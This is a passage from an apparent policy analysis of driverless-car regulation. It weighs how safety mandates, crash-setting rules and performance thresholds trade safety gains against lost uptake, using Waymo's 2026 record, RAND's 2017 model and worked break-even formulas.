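Waymo's troubles in 2026 are a more recent test. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut brought public scrutiny of the cars. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that the federal bill on emergency crews followed.

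Passengers reacted much less than politicians did. According to Hubbard, September was Waymo's busiest month ever in California, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. Complaints rose between the second and third quarters, although reported collisions fell from 291 to 201. Rides might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but there is no sign that it drove many people away.

After California's ban in November, Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Passengers in those cities lost the service because of the freeway incidents in California, even if they were willing to use it.

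### When early deployment backfires

A performance threshold certainly delays driverless cars, but releasing them too early could delay them longer. Shariff and colleagues (2021) worried that early accidents could create reluctance that would be very hard to overcome, and mentioned attacks on driverless cars after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian.

An analyst can compare the delay a rule causes with the delay it might prevent. For example, a threshold might hold driverless cars back for one year, while releasing them now would add a 20% chance of a scandal that stops them for three. The expected delay from early release is then 0.6 years, so releasing the cars now is still better. If the chance is 40%, the expected delay is 1.2 years, and waiting is better. A halt that comes later also removes more driverless miles per year than a delay at the start, because more people are using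 the cars by then.

A scandal can stop a company for good, as it did Cruise, but Waymo's growth suggests that the halt need not spread to other companies. An analyst should therefore multiply the length of the halt by the share of driverless miles it would affect. If the scandal in the example stopped only a company with a third of the miles, a 40% chance of it would add an expected delay of 0.4 years, and early release would again be better.

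### Reasons to doubt the gain

Demands for reassurance may rise as fast as companies meet them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" to expand. Koopman argues that a picture of one injured child affects people more than an average does, and that each story about a blocked fire engine adds to the public's concern. If that is right, a company could halve its crash rate and still face calls for new rules, because a growing fleet produces more stories.

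The demands may still have a limit. The failures Koopman lists are specific, and a company can fix them. California's second freeway restriction came after Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, so it is weak evidence that regulators are never satisfied. To show that demands are rising, researchers would have to ask people the same question over several years and find that they want more safety from cars with the same record.

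Official approval could make the next crash more damaging to public trust. Shariff and colleagues cite research on *betrayal aversion*, in which people reacted more angrily to harm from a product meant to protect them, awarding larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. If a government certifies a car as safe and the car then kills somebody, the public may lose trust in both the car and the certificate.

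Established companies may also support safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. A law requiring 100 million driverless miles before a company could carry passengers would suit Waymo, which has already driven 271 million. A newcomer might never be able to afford to drive that far. Excluding the newcomer protects every company's reputation if its cars are dangerous, but if they are as safe as Waymo's, passengers pay higher fares and some go back to driving. Human taxi drivers are established competitors too, which is a reason to be cautious about the Boston proposal to give unions seats on the committee that would advise on driverless cars.

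Finally, a rule cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. If one person in five knows that the state inspects driverless cars, and this persuades one in twenty of them to ride, the gain is 1% of the population. An unknown rule can still help by preventing a crash that would have made the news. In 2017, Shariff and colleagues suggested the opposite approach of calming the public with "fear placebos", cheap and highly visible gestures that do little to restrict the cars. These might work for a time, but the reaction to Cruise suggests they could backfire if people felt officials had misled them.

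### Adding trust to the estimate

To include trust, the analyst splits the uptake loss into separate effects:

net uptake loss = d − r − b

*d* is the uptake lost because the rule deters passengers or companies, *r* is the uptake gained because the rule reassures people, and *b* is the uptake saved by avoiding a backlash. Each is a percentage of the uptake expected with no rule and no scandal. A negative result means the rule raises uptake.

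The analyst estimates *b* as the expected loss of uptake from a scandal without the rule, minus the expected loss with it. Each expected loss is the chance of a scandal multiplied by the average uptake that would be lost over the period. If there is a 30% chance of losing 20% of uptake without the rule, the expected loss is 6%. If the rule cuts the chance to 20% and the loss to 10%, the expected loss is 2%, so *b* is 4%.

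The table applies this to an invented rule that deters 4% of uptake.

| | Rule alarms people | Rule builds some trust | Rule builds a lot of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterred (d) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Reassured (r) | −1% | 1% | 2% |
| Backlash avoided (b) | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Net uptake loss | 5% | 2% | −2% |

In the first column, *r* is negative because the rule reminds people of a danger they had not considered. A crash-setting rule could easily do this, and it would prevent few scandals because forced choices are so rare. It might still prevent an outcry over a car that killed several pedestrians to save its passenger. A rule requiring companies to give regulators complete crash footage would deter very few passengers and could prevent another scandal like Cruise's, so it would probably increase uptake overall.

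An analyst can easily count the same effect twice. If survey respondents rated a car after reading about the rule, their answers already combine *d* and *r*, and the analyst should add only *b*. Lives saved by preventing a crash count toward the rule gain, while *b* covers only the passengers who would have left after it.

### Evidence that would settle the sign

The most useful experiment would offer real rides in a city with robotaxis. Researchers could show some app users a notice that the state inspects the cars and can suspend the company, show others the company's own safety figures, and show a third group nothing. Everyone would see the same fares and could choose an ordinary taxi. Comparing how often the first and third groups booked driverless cars would show whether the notice reassured people or alarmed them.

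The researchers could then repeat the test after a widely reported crash, telling only some users how the regulator responded. This would help show whether oversight limits the damage to trust. Before telling participants anything, the researchers should also ask them what rules they think exist, because someone who assumes that the government inspects the cars may be alarmed to learn that it doesn't.

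Waymo's return to the freeways could provide a rougher test. The company needs official approval to resume in California but paused voluntarily in its other markets. If it resumes elsewhere without official approval, an analyst could compare how quickly passengers return to freeway trips in Los Angeles and Phoenix. A faster return in Los Angeles would suggest that approval helps, provided that fares, waiting times and the number of available cars changed similarly in both cities.

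## Calculating the balance of lives

By this stage an analyst has estimates, with ranges, of the safety gain, the rule gain and the net uptake loss. The analyst can use the two gains to calculate a break-even uptake loss, then compare it with the estimated loss. A rule that delays driverless cars without permanently deterring anyone from using them needs a second formula.

### The break-even

Let 1 stand for the number of deaths if people drove every mile. Let *u* be the driverless share of miles without the mandate and *v* the share with it. As before, *s* is the safety gain and *m* is the rule gain.

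Without the mandate, human drivers cover 1 − u of the miles at full risk, and driverless cars cover the rest at a risk of 1 − s:

deaths without the mandate = (1 − u) + u(1 − s) = 1 − us

The mandate cuts the risk on driverless miles to (1 − s)(1 − m). A driverless car then avoids s + (1 − s)m of the deaths a human driver would cause, instead of s:

deaths with the mandate = 1 − v(s + (1 − s)m)

The mandate saves lives if the second total is lower, which happens when

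v/u > s / (s + (1 − s)m)

The largest uptake loss that the mandate can cause without costing lives is therefore

tolerable loss = (1 − s)m / (s + (1 − s)m)

In the imagined country, where driverless cars halve the death rate and the rule prevents one in ten of the remaining deaths, the tolerable loss is 9.1%. The driverless share could fall from 50% to about 45.5% before the rule did more harm than good.

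The table gives the tolerable loss for other combinations. The smallest rule gain, 0.05%, is the earlier rough estimate for a utilitarian crash setting.

| Safety gain (s) | m = 0.05% | m = 1% | m = 10% | m = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45% | 8.3% | 47% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.012% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

A rule that prevents half of the remaining deaths saves lives overall unless it cuts uptake by more than 82% when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, or by more than 11% when they are 80% safer. Over a distance in which human drivers would kill 100 people, the 80% safer cars would kill 20, and the rule would save ten of them. If all the passengers went back to driving, 80 more people would die than without the rule. The deaths therefore balance when one passenger leaves for every eight who stay. The 10%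 safer cars would kill 90 people, so the rule would save 45, while a full return to driving would add only ten deaths. In that case, the deaths balance when four or five passengers leave for every one who stays.

When a technology is already very safe, a rule can improve it only a little, and people who refuse it lose a lot of protection. Even if the rule prevented every remaining death, the tolerable loss of uptake would be only 1 − s, or 20% for a car that is already 80% safer than a human driver. If the cars are no safer than human drivers, the tolerable loss is 100%, so the rule cannot increase deaths, however far uptake falls.

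The safety gain must be measured against what people would use instead. In the earlier table of refused rides, the substitutes carried 0.71 of the average human risk. A car that is 80% safer than the average driver is only 72% safer than that mixture, so the tolerable loss for a rule that prevents a tenth of deaths rises from 2.4% to 3.8%.

### What the survey figures would imply

In the 2015 American survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 to 21 when a law imposed the utilitarian setting. If these numbers were shares of miles driven, the uptake loss would be 64%, more than three times the largest loss that any rule could justify for cars 80% safer than human drivers. A rule that prevented half of the deaths driverless cars would still cause could justify a 64% loss only if the cars were less than about 22% safer than human drivers. In a country with 1,000 deaths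 a year under human driving, annual deaths would rise from 528 to 832 if the cars were 80% safer and the rule prevented 1% of the remaining driverless-car deaths.

The figure of 304 extra deaths is meaningless because 59 and 21 are median ratings, not shares of buyers or miles. The British survey did count people, and the 36% fall it found also exceeds the 20% limit, but the order of its questions may have exaggerated that fall.

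For a crash setting, though, whether the rule saves lives depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers uptake, so nobody needs a precise figure. With a safety gain of 80% and a rule gain of 0.05%, the tolerable loss is about one passenger in 8,000. A rule that drives away more than that causes more deaths than it prevents, while even a slight net increase in passengers adds to the lives it saves. No survey can measure uptake to one part in 8,000, but a good experiment with real rides might at least show whether uptake rises or falls.

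If half of all miles in the same country were driverless, 600 people would die each year without the rule. If the rule reduced uptake by 1%, four more would die each year.

### Rules that delay the cars

A performance threshold may delay driverless cars by a few years, after which they spread as they would have anyway but are safer. If the rule delays the whole adoption curve by *T* years but permanently raises the safety gain from *s* to *q*, the extra lives saved later must make up for those lost at the start.

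The calculation requires the average lag of the adoption curve, which is the average time from the first sales until a mile of driving switches to driverless cars, counting only miles that eventually switch. If uptake rises in a straight line for 30 years and then levels off, the average lag is 15 years. Once uptake has levelled off, the total lives saved are the same as if all those miles had switched at once, 15 years after the first sales.

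After *t* years, then, the lives saved are proportional to s(t − lag) without the rule and q(t − T − lag) with it. Setting the two equal gives the time the rule takes to repay the delay:

time to repay = T × q/(q − s) + average lag

For example, suppose a two-year delay raises the safety gain from 80% to 90%, and uptake rises over 30 years to cover all miles. The break-even time is 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18 years, plus the 15-year lag, for a total of 33 years from when the cars would first have gone on sale. In a country with 1,000 deaths a year under human driving, the rule has led to 480 additional deaths by year 18. That total then falls, reaching zero in year 33, after which the rule saves 100 lives a year.

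The fraction q/(q − s) is 1 divided by the tolerable loss, so the earlier table also applies to delays. If the tolerable loss is 11%, each year of delay takes nine years to make up for, plus the lag. For a crash setting with a tolerable loss of 0.0125%, a one-month delay would take more than 600 years to make up for.

The formula is valid only if its answer falls after both adoption curves have levelled off. If the answer is earlier, the analyst has to add up the lives year by year. For example, if a two-year delay raises the safety gain from 10% to 55%, the formula gives 17 years, but the year-by-year count shows that the rule makes up for the delay in under four.

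The rule also has to make the cars permanently safer than they would have become without it. In the 33-year example, if unregulated cars would have become 90% safer on their own within a decade, the rule never saves enough lives to make up for those lost to the delay. The main question in the best-known study of waiting is whether the cars would have improved that way on their own.

### RAND's model

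In 2017, the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published a model of how road deaths would change with and without driverless cars. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the user supplies the assumptions:

- how much people would drive in a future without driverless cars, and how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when driverless cars arrive, how quickly they spread and how far
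- how much extra travel they cause
- how safe they are at first, how that changes, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road

The model then gives the deaths in each year. Kalra and Groves are clear that it does not predict any of these inputs.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares a policy that lets people use autonomous vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's main report, *The Enemy of Good*, estimates that waiting would lead to more than half a million additional deaths in some cases.

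RAND illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

A simple calculation comes close to both totals. It assumes that uptake and safety rise in straight lines between the dates RAND gives, and that human drivers alone would cause an average of 53,000 deaths a year, a figure chosen to match the first total. The calculation then gives 570,000 for the second total. This method makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

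| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Introduced in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% safer by 2035 | 1,110,000 |
| The same, but 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first | 1,110,000 |
| Introduced in 2020 at 10% safer, levelling off at 46% safer in 2035 | 570,000 |
| Introduced in 2020 and always 10% safer | 130,000 |
| Introduced in 2040 at 90% safer | 570,000 |
| Introduced in 2026 at 90% safer, spreading as fast as the 2040 cars | 1,110,000 |

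The starting level of safety makes little difference, because so few self-driving cars are on the road in the early years. If they start 10% worse than human drivers instead of 10% better, about 8,000 more people die over 50 years, too few to change the rounded total. The result depends much more on whether the early cars improve. If they never get better than 10% safer, waiting until 2040 saves more than four times as many lives as introducing them early.

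Waiting also gives no lasting advantage in RAND's illustration. By 2040, when the nearly perfect cars arrive, the cars released early have already been just as safe for five years. From then on, the only difference is that late release leaves fewer driverless cars on the road. If early release left the cars stuck at 46% safer, the two policies would be level in 2070, and waiting would be ahead in every later year.

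### Whether cars improve through use

Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that real-world driving is essential for improving autonomous cars, although it exposes people to the risk the cars are supposed to reduce. Kalra thought one could even argue for releasing cars less safe than the average driver, if that made them improve quickly. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017), Groves said that nearly perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread use.

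Older safety devices improved after their release. Scanlon and colleagues describe how early airbags endangered some occupants and manufacturers later changed the design. By one estimate, airbags had caused 320 deaths by the start of 2009, while NHTSA credits frontal airbags with saving 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. But manufacturers could have discovered some of the danger in crash laboratories, and the comparison doesn't show how fast software learns.

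TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* reports that Kalra also compares the cars to new human drivers, whom the law allows on the road because they need practice. Koopman gives reasons to distrust the comparison, because 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers, they mature within a few years, and other people make allowances for them. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become more dangerous and stay that way for a long time, since software won't necessarily mature as quickly as young drivers do.

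Self-driving software can also learn while a person drives. In the "shadow" mode Kalra described in her testimony, the software makes its own decisions in the background, and engineers compare them with the driver's. A large fleet could collect years' worth of experience in weeks without extra risk to the public. She warned that nobody had validated the method, and that a company with no ordinary cars on the road might be unable to use it. If shadow mode works well, a rule that delays driverless use delays much less of the learning, and the case for early release is weaker.

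Russ Martin, an official at the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Mozes that RAND's analysis was "deeply speculative". That is a fair description of the inputs, but it applies equally to any argument for waiting, which also depends on guesses about how the cars would improve. A better objection is that the 500 scenarios are not independent pieces of evidence. If every scenario lets early cars catch up with late ones, the number of scenarios that favor early release doesn't show how likely it is to save more lives.

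### What has happened since 2017

*The Enemy of Good* describes conditions under which waiting would do about as well as early release. The cars would have to improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which seemed "implausible" to Kalra and Groves. Something close to this has happened for one company on city streets. Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles are only as far as Americans drive in about eight minutes, but the outside study of those miles already found 81% fewer injury crashes, better than the 75% that RAND counted as nearly perfect.

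This weakens the case for releasing cars at 10% safer. In the last row of the table, cars that become 90% safer by 2026 without wide use save as many lives as cars that everyone could buy in 2020. Waymo's record supports allowing small fleets that grow as the evidence improves, a policy between early release and a ban until the cars are nearly perfect. Its cars reached this level while driving passengers on public streets, which a strict ban would have prevented.

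Nobody can use the record to measure how much the cars improved with each million miles, either. Waymo combines nearly all its driverless miles in one comparison, because splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group. If the cars were already this safe when Waymo removed the human drivers, most of the improvement happened before deployment.

Other inputs have also turned out differently, including RAND's assumption that private buyers would be waiting for the first cars in 2020. Companies have instead put driverless cars mainly into commercial fleets, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, and Waymo's rides make up about 0.003% of miles driven in the United States. Linear growth to 80% in 40 years would have reached 12% by now. No federal rule required near-perfect cars in those years, so other obstacles must explain the slow start. This matters when choosing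 *T*, because a threshold that companies would take five years to meet causes no delay if the cars would have needed those five years anyway.

RAND's first illustration also assumes that road deaths will rise in a future without driverless cars. So far they have risen, from the 35,092 that Kalra gives for 2015 (1.12 per 100 million miles) to 39,345 in 2024 (1.20). But human driving has become much safer over a longer period. Scanlon and colleagues give a rate of 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles for 1976. If human drivers halved their death rate again and driverless cars did not improve, a safety gain of 80% today would shrink to 60%, and the tolerable loss for every rule would rise. At the 2024 level of deaths, the simple version of RAND's illustration gives about 830,000 lives saved by early introduction and 420,000 by waiting. Both totals are lower, but the ratio is the same.

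### The chance of a backlash

Kalra and Groves suggest that "a middle ground" may save the most lives, in a passage of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). They do not conclude that companies should release the cars as soon as they are slightly better than people. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. Groves told TTNews that the technology could go "on ice for 20 years".

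They did not say how likely a backlash would have to be for the middle ground to save more lives, but the simple calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose a crash in 2025 stops the early cars for 20 years, after which nearly perfect ones spread as in RAND's second future. Total lives saved by 2070 fall from 1.11 million to about 400,000. Now suppose a moderate threshold delays the start to 2025, when the cars are 50% safer, and removes any chance of a halt. If those cars also reach 90% by 2035 and spread at the slower of RAND's two speeds, they save about 950,000 lives. The threshold therefore results in about 165,000 fewer lives saved if there would have been no backlash, and about 550,000 more if there would have been one. On average, it saves more lives if the chance of a 20-year halt is above 23%.

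That probability is likely too high for the whole industry, since Waymo kept growing after Cruise lost its permits. If a halt would affect only a third of driverless miles, meeting the five-year threshold would require a chance of about 70%.

The model also leaves out hacking, according to TTNews. An attack could hit thousands of cars on the same day, so an average safety gain is a poor measure of that risk. An analyst could treat an attack like a backlash, estimating its probability, how many people it would kill and how long it would interrupt adoption.

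RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It says that neither he nor those companies influenced the work, which RAND funded with donations and its own income. The tie is a good reason to check the inputs, which anyone can do, and the arithmetic holds up. The assumption about learning does the most to favor early release, and therefore the industry.

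### What a lost driverless mile costs today

For an official deciding whether to restrict a robotaxi service next month, Waymo's crash record is more useful than scenarios that run to 2070. Over 271.3 million miles on city streets, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. On this record, every 100 million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars would lead to about 20 more serious crashes, and about 310 more crashes with an injury of any kind.

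Chance variation in Waymo's small count of serious crashes gives an estimate between 18 and 21. The estimates vary much more between cities, from nine in Phoenix to 37 in San Francisco. If deaths fall in proportion to injuries, an 80% reduction in the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles would save about one life over that distance.

These figures are appropriate for a small fleet. Waymo's comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. That is correct for one robotaxi among many human drivers, because removing it from a crash usually prevents the crash. If driverless cars replaced most of the traffic, the same method would count each prevented two-car collision twice. A police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average, so the figure of 20 would fall towards 11. The break-even formula has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the risk on each mile doesn't depend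 on who is driving the other cars.

The freeway pause in the summer of 2026 shows how to use the conversion. Waymo gave about 42,000 fewer rides a week in California in July and August than at its April peak. At four miles a ride, that is about 1.5 million fewer miles over nine weeks. If the pause caused the entire drop, and average human drivers drove those miles on city streets instead, they had about 0.3 more serious crashes and four or five more injury crashes than Waymo would have had. The pause therefore saved lives if keeping the cars off freeways prevented more than about a third of a serious crash. Because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, an official could reasonably expect that it did.

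### Varying the inputs

An analyst should give each input a low, a middle and a high value, calculate the result for every combination, and look for the input that changes the sign of the result. The next table applies this method to two rules in the imagined country, with 1,000 deaths a year under human driving and half of all miles driverless. It shows the change in yearly deaths, so a minus sign means the rule saves lives.

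| Rule | Net uptake loss | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash setting (m = 0.05%) | −1% | −0.7 | −2.6 | −4.1 |
| | 1% | +0.3 | +2.4 | +4.0 |
| | 10% | +4.8 | +25 | +40 |
| Conduct rule (m = 10%) | −1% | −46 | −28 | −14 |
| | 1% | −44 | −22 | −6 |
| | 10% | −36 | +3 | +31 |

Whether the crash setting saves or loses lives overall depends on uptake and never on how safe the cars are. More surveys of what people think is moral would not help to settle it. For the conduct rule, the result depends on both uptake and safety. If the uptake loss is 1%, the rule saves lives whatever the safety gain, so further work on the safety gain would change only the estimated size of the benefit. If the loss could be as high as 10%, the analyst needs to know whether the cars are barely safer than human drivers or much safer.

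Some combinations of inputs are less likely than others. A company whose cars are only 10% safer probably breaks more traffic rules, which would give a conduct rule more to correct, so a small safety gain is likely to come with a large gain from the rule. The inputs also go out of date. Koopman notes that every software update, equipment change and new area can make past crash data a worse guide to future crashes.

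RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that shares its name with the main report, lets users test rules that delay self-driving cars against their own assumptions. Those tests should include at least one future in which early cars stop improving and one in which cars improve just as fast without wide use, because early release looks worst in those futures.

The published result should give the break-even next to the expected uptake loss, so that readers who disagree with one can still use the other. With the 68% to 89% range from the outside study of Waymo, a rule that prevents a tenth of the remaining deaths breaks even at an uptake loss between 1.2% and 4.5%. An entry might read, "This rule saves lives if it reduces uptake by less than 1.2%, and increases deaths if it reduces uptake by more than 4.5%. We expect a loss of between zero and 3%, so it could do either. We would learn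 more from a trial with real passengers in one city than from another year of crash data."

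## Choosing a form of rule that costs less uptake

Instead of imposing a mandate, a government that wants driverless cars to behave better can set a default that owners may change, phase in a standard or make companies pay for the harm they cause. Some of these options keep most of a mandate's benefit and deter far fewer people from adopting the cars. The longest-running dispute about them is whether the state, the owner or nobody should choose a car's crash settings.

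### The case for a single setting

In 2017, the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should require every driverless car to minimise harm to everyone affected. They wrote that if owners could choose, people willing to sacrifice themselves would see selfish owners taking advantage of them and become selfish too. Bracanović quotes their prediction of "a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves" in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*.

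*Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides (Pan, 2022), summarises a numerical example. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be the one alone. A crash will kill everybody in one of the cars. If both cars minimise deaths, only the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own occupants, and each car is equally likely to control the outcome, an average of 1.5 people die.

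The table extends the example by giving the chance that Johanna, one of the three, dies in such a crash. Her setting applies to whichever car she is in.

| Johanna's setting | Other car is utilitarian | Other car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 33% | 67% |
| Self-protective | 17% | 50% |

Johanna cuts her risk by about 17 percentage points if she chooses the self-protective setting, whatever the other car does. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 50% instead of 33%. Game theorists call this form of the social dilemma described earlier a *prisoner's dilemma*.

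The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to forced choices, which are very rare. By the earlier rough figures, a utilitarian setting saves one life every eight years in the imagined country, so letting owners choose can cause at most one extra death in that time. The table also leaves out Johanna's option of driving herself. If driverless cars halve the death rate, the mandate's benefit disappears once one passenger in 2,000 goes back to driving because of it.

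Gogoll and Müller's argument is stronger for ordinary traffic. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 scenes at junctions, at merging points and on a highway. Their car minimised its own risk (selfish), other road users' risk (altruistic) or the average of the two (balanced). The balanced car took 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the selfish one and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car did worst overall because it took on so much risk itself.

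If those percentages applied to deaths, and half of the deaths in driverless-car crashes were inside the car, a rule requiring balanced driving would have a rule gain of about zero to 7%. The top of that range is more than 100 times the estimate for a crash setting. The range is only a rough guide, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and the researchers measured the expected severity of collisions, not deaths.

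Passengers would lose little safety. A car that was 80% safer for them than human driving would still be 78% safer. They may accept that loss, since Krügel found in a representative German survey that people were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

### Letting the passenger choose

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes giving passengers in self-driving cars a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, mainly for legal reasons. The law often excuses drivers who kill somebody to save their own lives, if they did not create the danger. Programmers are in no danger, so this defence may not cover one who decides in advance that a car will kill several pedestrians to save its passenger. If the passenger makes that choice, the defence may apply, though the passenger might still have to pay damages.

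A more realistic version of the knob would turn continuously, to set how much the passenger's life counts against a stranger's. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of death and takes the course with the lower score. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the stranger's is 0.4. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the stranger, the scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the stranger's risk is only 70%, the second score falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would swerve.

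At the extreme, a passenger might value their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. The car would then kill the stranger for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law could excuse this, and want legislators or courts to set a limit on selfishness. With a limit of 1.5 to 1, the car could impose a 90% risk of death on a stranger only if that spared its passenger a risk above 60%.

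They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, but the difference would be tiny if it reflected only forced choices. In the imagined country, selfish settings would kill two more pedestrians every eight years than utilitarian ones would. If each death costs insurers $10 million and driverless cars cover 42 billion miles a year, at 12,000 miles per car, the extra premium would be about 70 cents per car a year, too little to persuade many people to change the setting.

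Tesla already offers a similar control for speed in its Full Self-Driving system, which a person must supervise. Owners used to set a maximum speed but now choose from five profiles, ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to a Chinese technology news report (IT之家, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, 2026). American regulators asked Tesla about the fastest profile in October 2025, while they were already investigating 2.9 million of its cars (Shepardson, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, 2025). The regulators said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Engadget (*Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*).

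Making passengers liable for a setting improves behaviour only if they can control what the setting does. The owner of a Tesla pays the fines, but Tesla decides how fast each profile drives and can change it with a software update. Some owners say they often have to take over because the speed is wrong, so removing their control has reduced use of the system. People outside the car bear some of the risk. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that, in a Belgian road-safety group's test, the system broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally.

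Takaguchi and colleagues defend letting owners choose their car's setting, mainly because doing so may put the most people in driverless cars, though their survey supports that claim only indirectly. They also suggest allowing the choice at first, then imposing a single setting once driverless cars have largely replaced ordinary ones. The timing makes sense, because people couldn't respond to a mandate by going back to human driving when hardly any ordinary cars were left. But by then, owners might fight to keep a choice they were used to. Robotaxi passengers may never have that choice, because the company can set every car the same way.

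### The pedestrian's complaint

Pedestrians get no say in a car setting that somebody else chooses. Bracanović argues that you can assume a delivery driver agrees to bring you a pizza, but not that they agree to be run over so your car avoids hitting a lorry.

Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon and colleagues that shows how much the distribution of deaths can matter. Two companies' cars both prevent 80% of deaths. One company's cars kill equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians, while the other's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger. Suppose human drivers would have killed 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians. The first company's cars kill ten of each. The second company's kill two passengers and 18 pedestrians, so pedestrians are barely safer than with human drivers.

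The total is 20 deaths either way, and the second company would probably sell more cars, so it would be the better choice if only lives and uptake mattered. But the pedestrian's complaint is a good reason to limit how much risk any car may shift to people outside it, even if the limit deters a few buyers.

Bracanović objects to a mandatory setting too, and compares it to a hospital that kills a healthy visitor and uses the organs to save five patients. Even if the scheme saved lives, people would be afraid to visit hospitals. Bracanović expects people to fear the cars more, because everybody uses roads. Greater fear seems unlikely if the setting kills one passenger every eight years, although people may fear a rare danger more than its frequency justifies. Unlike hospital visitors, pedestrians can at least vote on a mandatory setting.

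Bracanović proposes building cars that cannot choose one life over another. This is attractive for forced choices, because it gives buyers less to object to and sacrifices very little safety. It does not work for ordinary driving, where every choice of speed or distance shifts some risk. The best arrangement is probably no rule on whom to sacrifice, a firm limit on the everyday risk to people outside the car, and freedom for owners within that limit.

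### Alternatives to an immediate mandate

The same comparison of uptake and behaviour applies to other kinds of rule.

| Instrument | Effect on uptake | Effect on behaviour | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default that users may change | Small loss | Improves it until users switch the feature off | European speed assistance |
| Phased threshold | Postpones the loss and may shrink it | Improves later than under an immediate mandate | EU distraction warnings, 2026 |
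| Limited deployment with reporting | Holds it down for a time | Reveals faults to correct | American crash reporting, amended in 2025 |
| Liability | Raises prices, most for dangerous cars | Rewards anything that prevents claims | British rules on self-driving cars |
| Disclosure | Could raise or lower it | Works best for features that protect the buyer | American draft speed-assistance rating, 2026 |
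| Subsidy | Raises it | Changes it only if payment depends on behaviour | Britain's Electric Car Grant, 2025 |

**Defaults.** New cars in the European Union must have speed assistance. RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* describes a system that sounds a warning and then slows the car, unless the driver presses hard on the accelerator. How long people leave such a feature on depends largely on whether they trust it. In a European survey reported by the motoring federation FIA, only 12.8% of drivers switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but about a third switched off lane keeping, which many considered less reliable (FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026)).

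ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of German lorry drivers switched off lane keeping. Some distrust is justified: Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that researchers found British cars displaying speed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. If a fifth of users switch a feature off, a rule's 10% safety gain falls to about 8%, or lower if those users need it most.

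**Phased thresholds.** The EU required distraction warnings in new models from July 2024 and in all new vehicles from July 2026 (Larkin, 2026, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles*). Leaked plans would go further with speed assistance, making it brake to enforce the limit from 2030 (Auto Świat, *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy*).

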